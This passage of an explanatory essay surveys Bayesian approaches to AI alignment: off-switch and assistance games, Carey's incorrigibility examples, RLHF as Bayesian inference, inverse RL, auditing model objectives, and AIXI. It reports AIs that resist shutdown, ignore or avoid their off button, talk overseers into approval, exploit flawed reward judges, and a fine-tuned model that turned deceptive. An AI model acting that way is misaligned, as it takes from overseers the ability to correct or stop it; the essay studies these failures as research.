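MIRI worries about an AI whose probabilities are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sums up the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour. It could welcome corrections about the colour while ignoring every objection to the paperclips. The diner who goes to café B out of habit is a more ordinary case. After 50 visits, the observer gave the truth about her a probability of two in a billion. With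 the stakes used here, an AI that certain would defer to her only if it thought her error rate was below two in a billion.

Designers could make the AI less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. Suppose they make it defer to a person who errs 10% of the time, even when it is 95% sure of its action. If the 95% is accurate, deferring loses 0.5 units per decision on average. If the AI is overconfident and the real figure is 60%, acting is worth 2 units and deferring is worth 5, a gain of 3. Deferring is therefore better on average if there is more than a one in seven chance that the AI is overconfident by that much. This seems worthwhile for an early system that nobody fully understands, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that exaggerated uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

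An AI can also have good reason to overrule someone because it knows something about the world that they don't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an AI with the right goal to resist being shut down. Suppose an AI has read a safety report showing that an action is worth +10, while the person hasn't read it and would stop the action. The AI gets 10 by acting and 0 by deferring, even if it knows her preferences perfectly. The AI could show her the report, but that only works if she has the time and expertise to understand it.

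### Errors in the AI's own model

The off-switch theorem assumes that the AI's beliefs about U are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen when they aren't. In his game, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the gamble's value and tells the AI what to do. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which makes the AI think the gamble is worth either 2 or 54.

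An AI with this bug takes the gamble whatever the person says, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. In 5% of games the bug is present and the gamble is really worth −50, which lowers her average result by 2.5 units per game. She can win at most 2 per game, so she loses on average however well she plays. An off button doesn't help, because the AI treats her pressing it as uninformative. Carey tried several fixes.

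| Design | What an AI with the bug does | Can the person come out ahead on average? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | No |
| The AI always obeys the button | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 |
| It always obeys, but can avoid situations where the button works | Avoids them | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does an AI without the bug | No, she breaks even |
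| As above, but shutting down pays what carrying on would have paid, and avoiding the button has a small cost | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but avoiding the button brings a small gain | Avoids the button | No |

The last two rows show that the repair is fragile. The AI keeps its off button only if it can't find a slightly better use for the button's parts.

Another proposal had the AI obey for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts the person's orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey's counterexample is an AI that can't distinguish two actions, one good and one bad. Because it treats them as the same action, it predicts the person's choice perfectly and passes the check. It then performs the bad action every time, which means it never shuts down if shutting down was the good one.

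Carey invented the odds and losses in these games, so they don't show how often such failures would happen. But an off switch is meant for cases in which everything else has gone wrong, so it is a poor backup if it works only when the prior and the reward model are right. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, and an AI with no incentive to remove it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the framework of assistance games.

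Two more recent proposals rely less on the AI's uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI already trying to maximize a person's utility, which nobody knows how to build reliably. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts being shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the AI a small set of separate utility functions for safety. It proves that these are enough to make the AI corrigible in a one-round version of the off-switch game where the person and the AI see different things.

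### Influencing the person

Like the agents Armstrong worried about, an AI that learns from what people say might try to influence what they say. The assistance game removes this incentive, because θ is fixed from the start and the AI's reward depends on θ, whatever the person says about it.

For the sandwich drone, phoning to ask an honest question was worth 0.9. A leading question that always gets the answer "home" gives the drone no information. The drone would still be 70% sure of "work" but would have lost 0.1 by calling, leaving it with 0.6. A Bayesian agent that accounts for how its question affects the answer can't expect to push its own beliefs in a direction it has chosen. If the drone's model of the owner omits this effect, it will take the answer at face value and deliver the sandwich to the owner's home, which is probably the wrong place.

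The incentive to influence a decision about the off switch is harder to remove. In the earlier example, where the AI is 95% sure its action is good and the person errs 10% of the time, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5. But if the AI can talk her into approving whatever it proposes, deferring is worth 9 too. The AI then has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch no longer protects her. If the AI can also change what she wants, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, θ isn't fixed and the basic assistance game no longer describes the situation.

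### People who don't yet know what they want

In an assistance game the person knows θ, but real people often have to try something to find out whether they like it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied how a robot could help someone who is still learning what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another one, and only the person sees the reward.

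If the person already knows what she likes and suggests it most often, the robot can pull whichever arm she has suggested most so far, and the total it loses through mistakes stays finite however long they play. Chan and colleagues proved that the same strategy can fail forever if she is still learning what she likes.

Suppose a diner knows that a café meal is worth 0.6. A noodle shop serves a meal worth 1 on 80% of visits and a meal worth 0 on the rest, so it is worth 0.8 on average. She tries it once and then always chooses the place with the highest average so far. If her one bowl of noodles is bad, which happens 20% of the time, she never goes back on her own. A robot that treats her choices as informed will keep taking her to the café, while one that accounts for her still learning will sometimes take her back to the noodle shop, though less and less often over time. Chan and colleagues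 proved that this kind of help lets the pair settle on the best option, as long as she most often suggests whatever has been best on average so far.

People who learn less well alone can be easier for a robot to help. Someone who stays with an option after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone. But if wins and losses are the only outcomes, the robot can infer the last result from the person's next suggestion, so it can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself.

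Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to help simulated people in games with four arms and 50 rounds. The table shows how much reward the robot added or lost in each game.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot with the right model of her | Robot that assumes she already knows what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
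| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the robot that ignored the person's learning did worse than no robot. The near-optimal learner needed no help, and even a robot with the right model of her hindered her slightly, because its training was only approximate. The experiment supports the claim that learning matters, but it simulated every person with a short program, and a robot that assumed the wrong kind of learning often did harm too.

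### A verdict from inside and a larger game

In 2026, Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, thought that essentially nobody in AI safety had built on the paper and that assistance games in general had never caught on. By 2022 the standard method was to train a reward model on people's comparisons, with no second player and no explicit allowance for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. Chan judged that assistance games had been too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and that they hadn't been very fruitful as theory either. He still thought that people learn their preferences by experience. But his paper had left a neural network to model this, so it gave other researchers little to use.

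The best evidence that assistance games can work in a complicated setting comes from *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), in which an assistant helps people build houses in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 places, each of which can hold one of ten block types (including air). There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

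A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that it was too hard to learn to guess the goal and to act on the guess from the same noisy signal. Their own algorithm separates the two. It is based on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, and works as follows:

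1. A neural network reads everything that has happened so far and predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next.
2. The assistant uses those predictions to simulate many possible continuations and picks the action that leads to the best ones.
3. Training adjusts the network to match the true blueprint, what the person did, the rewards that followed and the actions that the search preferred.

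The predicted blueprint serves as the posterior over θ. The network learns to approximate this posterior from games in which the blueprint is known, rather than computing it by applying Bayes's rule to 10⁴⁰⁰ hypotheses.

A simulated person working alone built 71% of a house using 200 actions. With the new assistant, the two built 80%, and the person used 158 actions. The assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

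The assistant also needs to train with a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several such models with recordings of five people building houses, and the models based on the assumptions of earlier work did badly.

| Model of the person | Error in predicting people's actions when building alone | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately softmax (trained with PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
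| Reward maximizer (trained with AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model closest to the softmax rule was the worst at predicting people. The model trained to imitate people predicted them best but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. A combination of the two predicted people almost as well and built nearly as fast as they did, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant.

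They then had 16 people each build a house four times, in random order: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. The new assistant had learned to take corrections. When someone removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

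This is good evidence against the view that assistance games are too hard to solve outside toy problems, although 16 people is a small sample and the study didn't include an assistant trained with a reward model. It is much less relevant to the objections above. The participants knew exactly what they wanted because they had a blueprint, the goals came from a collection of houses like those used in training, and nobody tested whether the assistant would let people switch it off.

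Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, given the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They argue that the assistant would have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would still be scoring it against the real task. But a language model can make mistakes as a judge, unlike the program that keeps score in Minecraft, which can't be wrong about where a block belongs. An assistant trained on the model's judgments could learn to exploit those mistakes.

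*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses assistance games to decide when a language model assistant should ask a question. It describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language instead of as numbers in a reward function, but the assistant still needs a model of how a user with each intention would talk.

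## From hand-written models of people to language models

In February 2016 Evans presented the model of Alice and Beth at an AI conference. By September he and Stuhlmüller were also working on a different problem, in a project that Kumar lists as "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals". People's considered judgments take time and thought, so the researchers wanted AI to predict them from evidence that is easier to get.

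The 2016 model infers what the smoker wants from his smoking, so it needs a theory of how cravings lead to smoking. A system of the new kind would instead predict what he would say about smoking after an hour's careful thought, perhaps from a few of his quick answers. Researchers can check that prediction by giving him the hour, whereas nobody can observe his true utility function. But they have to assume that his considered judgment is the right target, and he may still be wrong after an hour's thought.

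Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2018 report on predicting deliberative judgments, which he wrote with Stuhlmüller and five others. In a talk that May, which Ought published, Stuhlmüller said the team had so far found it hard to predict anything non-trivial about people's responses in the data it had collected.

### Thinking in fifteen-minute pieces

In 2018 Evans and Stuhlmüller also began work under a second grant from the Future of Life Institute, for $225,000. The grant's abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023), lists inverse reinforcement learning among approaches that are "arguably not safely scalable", on the grounds that an AI can become unaligned once its cognitive resources exceed those of its human overseer.

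The alternative in the abstract is Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI. This team is slow but more capable than the AI alone, so it can oversee the training of a better AI. The person then works with copies of the new AI, and the process repeats. The overseer is meant to always be more capable than the AI being trained.

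Evans and Stuhlmüller couldn't test this directly with the AI of 2018, so they proposed having people play the AI's part. It would work only if people can solve hard problems by splitting them into many small, mostly independent tasks, which is known as factored cognition. Factored cognition became the main project of Ought, a nonprofit where Evans sat on the board and, from 2019, worked as a researcher.

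Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to 100 very fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own. In Ought's version with real people, nobody sees the whole problem. Each person gets one question in a workspace and can answer it, take notes or ask sub-questions, which go to other people.

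In one of Stuhlmüller's examples, people would do by hand the Bayesian inference that the software did for the three coins in *agentmodels.org*. This would take just as much work. If every question leads to 100 others, there are ten billion questions five levels down, and automating 90% of them would still leave a billion for people. The plan was therefore to record how people worked, train a system to imitate them, and eventually have it replace whole branches of the tree of questions.

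Stuhlmüller hoped to "punt" on value learning. Designers would build AI out of reasoning steps that people endorse, rather than decide in advance how preferences produce behaviour, so that the AI would be uncertain about values where people are. He said this was far from a guarantee of good results. He also thought that problems that require learning concepts over a long time, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook, would be hard to solve this way.

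In 2020, Ought published experiments in which people evaluated arguments about film reviews one step at a time. By September 2022, it had produced a software library and a tutorial for building programs out of calls to language models, which now did the small tasks that people had done before.

Evans also moved to language models. In 2021 he co-wrote TruthfulQA, a test of whether such models repeat common human misconceptions, and in 2022 a paper on teaching them to express uncertainty in words. He now directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, and says on his website that his current focus includes deception and situational awareness in AI systems.

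### Reward models as a simpler version of the same inference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the standard method for language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes its two stages. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer. They then train the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

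The usual likelihood in the first stage is

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. This is the softmax rule for two options with α = 1. An answer that scores one unit higher wins 73% of the time, exactly like the diner's favourite café. A reward model therefore does the café observer's job, but with most of the 2016 model taken out.

| | Evans and colleagues' model | Reward model in RLHF |
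|---|---|---|
| What the person values | A utility for each of a few restaurants | A neural network's score for any text |
| How the person makes mistakes | Softmax noise and hyperbolic discounting | Softmax noise only |
| What the person believes | A probability for each state of the world | Not modelled |
| What comes out | A posterior over all of these | One best estimate of the scores |

The last row matters when there is little evidence. Suppose people prefer answer A in three out of four comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1 units. It would be the same if they preferred A in 30 out of 40, so this single estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A Bayesian who began by treating every rate of preferring A as equally likely would be 81% sure that people favour A in the first case and 99.9% sure in the second.

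Leaving out the rater's beliefs causes the same problem here as it did with the robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball. If a rater approves of a confident falsehood because she doesn't know it is false, the reward model learns to score confident falsehoods highly. The reward model also treats disagreement between raters as noise. Suppose 60 raters always prefer blunt answers and 40 always prefer gentle ones. The best fit scores blunt answers 0.4 units higher, as if every rater mildly preferred bluntness and often chose the other answer by mistake. Korbak and colleagues note that raters in two large studies agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time, which makes it doubtful that there is one true reward.

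In return, nobody has to write down the states of the world, the possible goals or a theory of planning. A neural network can score an essay, a joke or a medical answer, while the hand-written models needed a new program for each small world. Chan drew much the same contrast when looking back on assistance games.

### The Bayesian form of the training penalty

The penalty in the second stage turns out to have a Bayesian interpretation. Let π₀ be the original language model, which gives every text x a probability π₀(x), and let π be the model after training. Training tries to maximize

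average of r(x) under π − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where D is the KL divergence from earlier and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to write the single highest-scoring text every time. With it, Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β · ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

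This has the form of Bayes's rule. The original model is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood. Suppose the original model chooses among three answers to a question:

| Answer | Reward | Original probability | Best probability if β = 10 | If β = 1 | If β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 60% | 57% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Useful | 1 | 30% | 31% | 38% | 5% |
| Excellent | 2 | 10% | 12% | 34% | 95% |

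A large β keeps the model close to its prior, while a small one makes the reward count as overwhelming evidence.

Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of this view is that it separates the question of which distribution of texts the developers want from the question of how to get a model to produce it. They compare this to the split between modelling and inference in probabilistic programming, citing Goodman and Stuhlmüller. Reinforcement learning is then only one way to do the inference. Another is to generate texts with the original model and discard the unacceptable ones.

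However, this posterior is a distribution over answers. RLHF has no posterior over what people want, as a Bayesian value learner does, because it treats the reward r as known. If the reward model scores a bad answer five units too high and β is 1, the update makes that answer's odds e⁵, or about 148, times too high. The prior limits the damage only if the original model was unlikely to write such an answer.

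The result also describes an ideal endpoint that real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that, in practice, explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. With a penalty, a model can get a higher score from the reward model at the same distance from π₀, but it does no better on the reward the developers actually care about. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view does little to help developers choose settings such as β.

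A reward can be learned from demonstrations, as in the original inverse reinforcement learning, as well as from comparisons. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) fits a reward that separates expert answers from a small language model's own answers. The reward uses eight named features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, so people can inspect what it favours. A model trained to imitate the expert answers beat the original model in 79.0% of decided comparisons, and further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. The experiment supports the method, but it doesn't test learning from people, despite the paper's title, because the expert answers came from GPT-5.1 and another language model judged the results.

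### Language models inside Bayesian models

Some researchers kept the explicit model of the person and used language models to supply parts that had taken a lot of work to write by hand. Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the early inverse planning studies, defends this general direction in *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026), where he argues for combining language with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of cognition.

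One obvious use is to interpret what people say. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), a player in the maze of keys, doors and gems asks an assistant for the red key when there are three red keys. The assistant works out which one the player means as follows:

1. For each gem the player might want, it plans what the two of them should do together, allowing for softmax noise.
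2. It picks out important steps of each plan that the player might mention, such as handing over a particular key.
3. A language model estimates how likely a person is to use the player's exact words to ask for those steps.
4. Bayes's rule combines this with how well the player's movements fit each plan.
5. The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each goal.

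The calculation must leave out the assistant's own behaviour. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still could take its own inaction as evidence that the player's goal requires no help.

| Evidence or method | Average probability given to the true goal in the maze | In a simulated household |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
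| GPT-4V, a language model that could read images | 0.29 | – |
| People | 0.67 | – |

There were four gems, so guessing would score 0.25. GPT-4V is an old model, and its score is weak evidence about current ones. The first three rows are more useful because they compare the same system given different evidence. They show that a short request can add a great deal to what someone's movements reveal. In the maze, the pair also finished with shorter plans when the system used both kinds of evidence than when it used either alone.

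Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still had to write out the rules of both worlds and the possible goals, and the assistant considered every goal. They acknowledge that this stops working when there are too many goals, plans and commands. The assistant also can't ask which key the player means.

In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the model of the person too. In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them while she isn't looking, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. To infer what she believes, the program prompts GPT-4o for the relevant variables, their possible values and how probable each value is given the other variables. It then combines the answers with Bayes's rule. If the result is too uncertain, the program adds another variable, such as Kavya's goal, or includes earlier events from the story.

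Across five benchmarks, the program answered 80.9% of questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. Its advantage was largest on a benchmark with very long descriptions (75.5% against 44.0%) and small on short stories like Kavya's (86.9% against 82.4%). With hand-specified models, the same program answered 82.7% correctly across the five benchmarks, so automating the choice of model lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points.

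But the program chooses a model by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for complexity. Certainty is a poor guide when the model is wrong. The observer who watched the diner with the habit became almost perfectly certain of a false answer, which would have passed this test. Zhang and colleagues also found that the program sometimes misses relevant variables or gets probabilities wrong when several hypotheses are similar.

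*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models people without representing their beliefs or desires. From observations of someone's behaviour, a language model writes short Python programs that might produce it, such as "pick up each toy and put it on a chair". Bayes's rule then gives more weight to the programs that best predict the person's actions. This method improved predictions by up to 50% over competing methods, including AutoToM, and matched human accuracy at predicting people's moves in a grid game.

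Good prediction may be enough for driving past pedestrians or working beside someone. But Christiano's objection applies again to learning values, since a program that predicts when the smoker will light up contains no information about whether he wants to quit.

### Teaching a language model to update

A language model can also do the updating itself. For example, a travel assistant should become more confident about what a customer likes with each choice the customer makes. Bayes's rule determines how much more confident, as it did for the café observer.

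*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) proposes training language models on examples of such updating. The models learn to mimic the predictions of an optimal Bayesian model, as van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. Training on these predictions differs from training on the right answers, because an ideal observer who has seen one visit will often guess the next one wrongly. A language model that copies those guesses can learn how far to trust limited evidence. Qiu's paper concludes that language models can learn reasoning skills from examples and apply them in new domains.

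This is encouraging for a method whose exact calculations are rarely feasible beyond toy worlds. But researchers must choose the Bayesian teacher's prior and likelihood. A language model that imitates the café observer perfectly would repeat the observer's mistake about the diner with the habit. So the training helps more with the computational difficulty of inference than with misspecification.

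### Working out what a language model is after

Developers also need to know what language models themselves have learned to pursue. In one experiment, Evans's team trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it didn't mention to the user. The model then became deceptive and gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. The team calls this emergent misalignment.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans offered a partly Bayesian explanation. The training examples fit both an assistant that is malicious in general and one that is malicious about code but ethical about everything else. The prior therefore matters, and the second assistant would be a very strange character to find in the text the model originally learned from. He stressed that nobody has a full explanation. Neural networks can also learn narrow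 habits, and the retrained model misbehaved only some of the time.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer a language model's objective from its answers. They first trained several small models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew which objective the method should recover. They then gave the method pairs of texts, one from the trained model and one from the original, and labelled the trained model's text as preferred. The method represented the reward as a weighted sum of text features, with a Gaussian prior over the weights. It updated this prior with the same pairwise likelihood as RLHF, but kept an approximate posterior instead of a single estimate.

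The evidence came in five rounds. With each round, the posterior narrowed and the inferred reward distinguished toxic texts from harmless ones more accurately. Bou and colleagues then used the average reward from each round to train a fresh copy of the original model. The model trained on the first round's reward exploited errors in that reward and wrote broken fragments that contained no toxic words. Models trained on the later rewards stayed fluent, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did in training with the true classifier.

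The retraining is the best evidence because it tests whether the inferred reward works when a model optimizes it. The narrowing is much weaker evidence, since a posterior also narrows around a wrong answer when the model is misspecified. The case was also easy in other ways, because the auditor could compare each model with a version from before the training and had to identify only a single known objective. On helpfulness, which is harder to define, it correctly identified the trained model's answer in only about 73% of pairs.

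Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows why it would help to see the calculation behind an action, and researchers can partly see that calculation in a language model. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Okcu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's location and other facts from the network's internal activity, and treated these readings as the agent's beliefs. They inferred its values from its moves, using a softmax model of choice.

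The belief–action gap is the expected value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs. Suppose it is 80% sure that it is in a square where going right is worth 3 and going up is worth 1. If it is wrong, going right is worth 0 and going up is worth 5. Going right has an expected value of 2.4 and going up 1.8, so an agent that goes up has a gap of 0.6. Perfect information would raise the expected value from 2.4 to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4, but the gap doesn't include this loss of 1.0, which comes from ignorance.

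Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the agent had to act at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing, so its actions fitted its measured beliefs and values better. But the measured beliefs had become vaguer, and the probes' top guess for the agent's location was right 13% of the time after the reasoning, down from 35%.

Both measurements are rough. The inferred values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves in new situations before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately in the two conditions, so some of the fall in the gap may reflect a better fit. A probe can also miss information that the network encodes in another form.

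Other results don't depend on the inferred values. In three cases, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it. When its preferred move changed during reasoning, its answers to questions about the current state went from right to wrong or wrong to right only 2% of the time. Adding a sentence that recommended the second-best move usually made the agent switch, including in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% likely to make another move. But altering the network's internal activity to push it towards a chosen move worked only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random change of the same size.

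## The AI itself as a Bayesian reasoner

The café observer can only learn about preferences that somebody has put on the list. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a prior that needs no hand-written list because it covers every method of prediction that a computer could follow. Alignment theorists later used a reasoner with this prior as a model of a very capable AI. This is the third use of Bayes's rule from the first section, in which the rule describes the AI's own thinking, whether or not the AI is thinking about people's preferences.

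### A prior over every program

Imagine a computer that can run any program, and write the program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program comes up about one time in a thousand, and a particular 20-bit program about one time in a million. The probability that the computer's output begins with a sequence of observations x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p whose output begins with x

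To find the probability that observation b comes next after the sequence x, Solomonoff's reasoner divides M(xb) by M(x). This is Bayes's rule with programs as the hypotheses and a prior that favours short ones. Programs can use further coin tosses as they run, so the hypotheses include random processes such as dice rolls.

The main attraction of this prior is a guarantee, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains by treating each hypothesis as an expert. A prediction's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. A Bayesian's total score exceeds any expert's by at most −ln(the expert's prior probability). For a 1,000-bit program, that is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, which is less than 0.001 per observation over a million observations. In the long run, then, the reasoner predicts about as well as any program,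 including programs nobody has thought of.

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent, AIXI. At each step AIXI has a record of its past actions, observations and rewards, and it gives each possible action a the value

V(a) = the sum of 2^(−length of q) × (future reward if q is the world) over the programs q that fit the record

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming that it will keep choosing as well as it can after each new observation. It is therefore an expected-utility maximizer with Solomonoff's prior. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce output.

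### Why theorists began with an agent nobody could build

One reason was a family of betting arguments. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that the café is open and also 60% sure that it is shut. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the café is open, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it is shut. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 on tickets that together pay exactly $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this kind of argument, known as a Dutch book, to support the laws of probability, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used a similar one to support expected utility.

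If a very capable AI would avoid throwing money away like this, theorists could say something about it without knowing how anyone would build it. Yudkowsky went further in a passage that *Against strong bayesianism* quotes, writing that Bayesian probability theory would explain both the successes and the failures of any approximation people use. The argument has gaps, since an agent can avoid being exploited without a complete ranking of its options, as Thornley's rule for the traveller's tickets showed. But the argument gave the researchers at MIRI a reason to expect the Bayesian ideal to be informative.

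The other reason was that AIXI is a formula, precise enough for researchers to prove what it would do. Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to that of a theoretical computer scientist, who may study an abstract model that nobody would ever run in order to understand something that also matters for the programs people do run. They think AIXI captures one part of realistic reasoning, approximate Bayesian updating over hypotheses that are nearly good enough, and they set out to find the parts it leaves out.

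### When the truth isn't on the list

Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the reasoner's hypotheses. It can fail even for a fair coin. Suppose an observer thinks the coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and considers both equally likely at first. Neither hypothesis is true. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them, so after h heads and t tails the odds are 2^(h − t).

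| Heads minus tails | Odds that the coin favours heads | Probability that it favours heads | Predicted chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% | 33% |
| −5 | 1 to 32 | 3% | 34% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| +5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 66% |
| +10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 67% |

The lead of heads over tails is a random walk. A lead of 10 in either direction is ordinary after 100 tosses, and so is a lead of 100 after 10,000. A lead of 100 gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. But with probability 1, the walk passes every level in both directions infinitely often. The observer will therefore become almost certain that the coin favours heads, then almost certain that it favours tails, and will keep switching between the two forever.

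With the misspecified models of people described earlier, the posterior settled on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Here the two hypotheses tie at 0.059, so the posterior doesn't settle on either. An exact tie is unusual, but a near tie can delay settling for a long time. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, heads' lead over tails grows by an average of one every fifty tosses, while chance moves the lead by about the square root of the number of tosses. The two effects are equal at 2,500 tosses, so the observer may keep switching between the hypotheses for thousands of tosses before settling on one.

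A guarantee like Solomonoff's still holds for this observer, whose total score stays within ln 2, about 0.69, of the better hypothesis's. But the guarantee is of little use here, because both hypotheses score about 0.752 per toss on average, which is worse than the 0.693 from saying "50%" every time. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, even when predictions are nearly as good as the best expert's, the posterior can swing forever, probabilities can be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes can be wrong.

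An observer could add the hypothesis that none of its other hypotheses is right. Bayes's rule can compare this hypothesis with the others only if it assigns a probability to each observation. For the coin, 50% for each outcome will do, but in a complicated world it is hard to choose probabilities that let the observer detect a serious error without rejecting every useful model, because real data never fit a simple model exactly.

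AIXI's own list does contain the fair coin, but the guarantee covers only its predictions, not its actions. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability. One shows that AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the world is a random draw from Solomonoff's prior, but this is nearly the definition of AIXI. Another concerns a version of AIXI that sometimes picks a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts on it. This version eventually does as well as possible in any world that behaves like a program with access to coin tosses.

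### An agent that is part of its world

A real AI can't meet the assumption by adding hypotheses to its list. It is a physical part of the world, so a complete model of the world would have to contain a complete model of the AI, including the world model itself. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded. AIXI avoids the problem only because it is outside the world it models and much larger than that world.

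Besides size, another obstacle is that what is being predicted may react to the prediction. If builders can see a map of their unfinished road and build the road to prove the map wrong, no amount of paper or computing power will make the map accurate. Two rock-paper-scissors players who could each predict the other better than chance would face the same problem, since each would change their move in response to the other's prediction.

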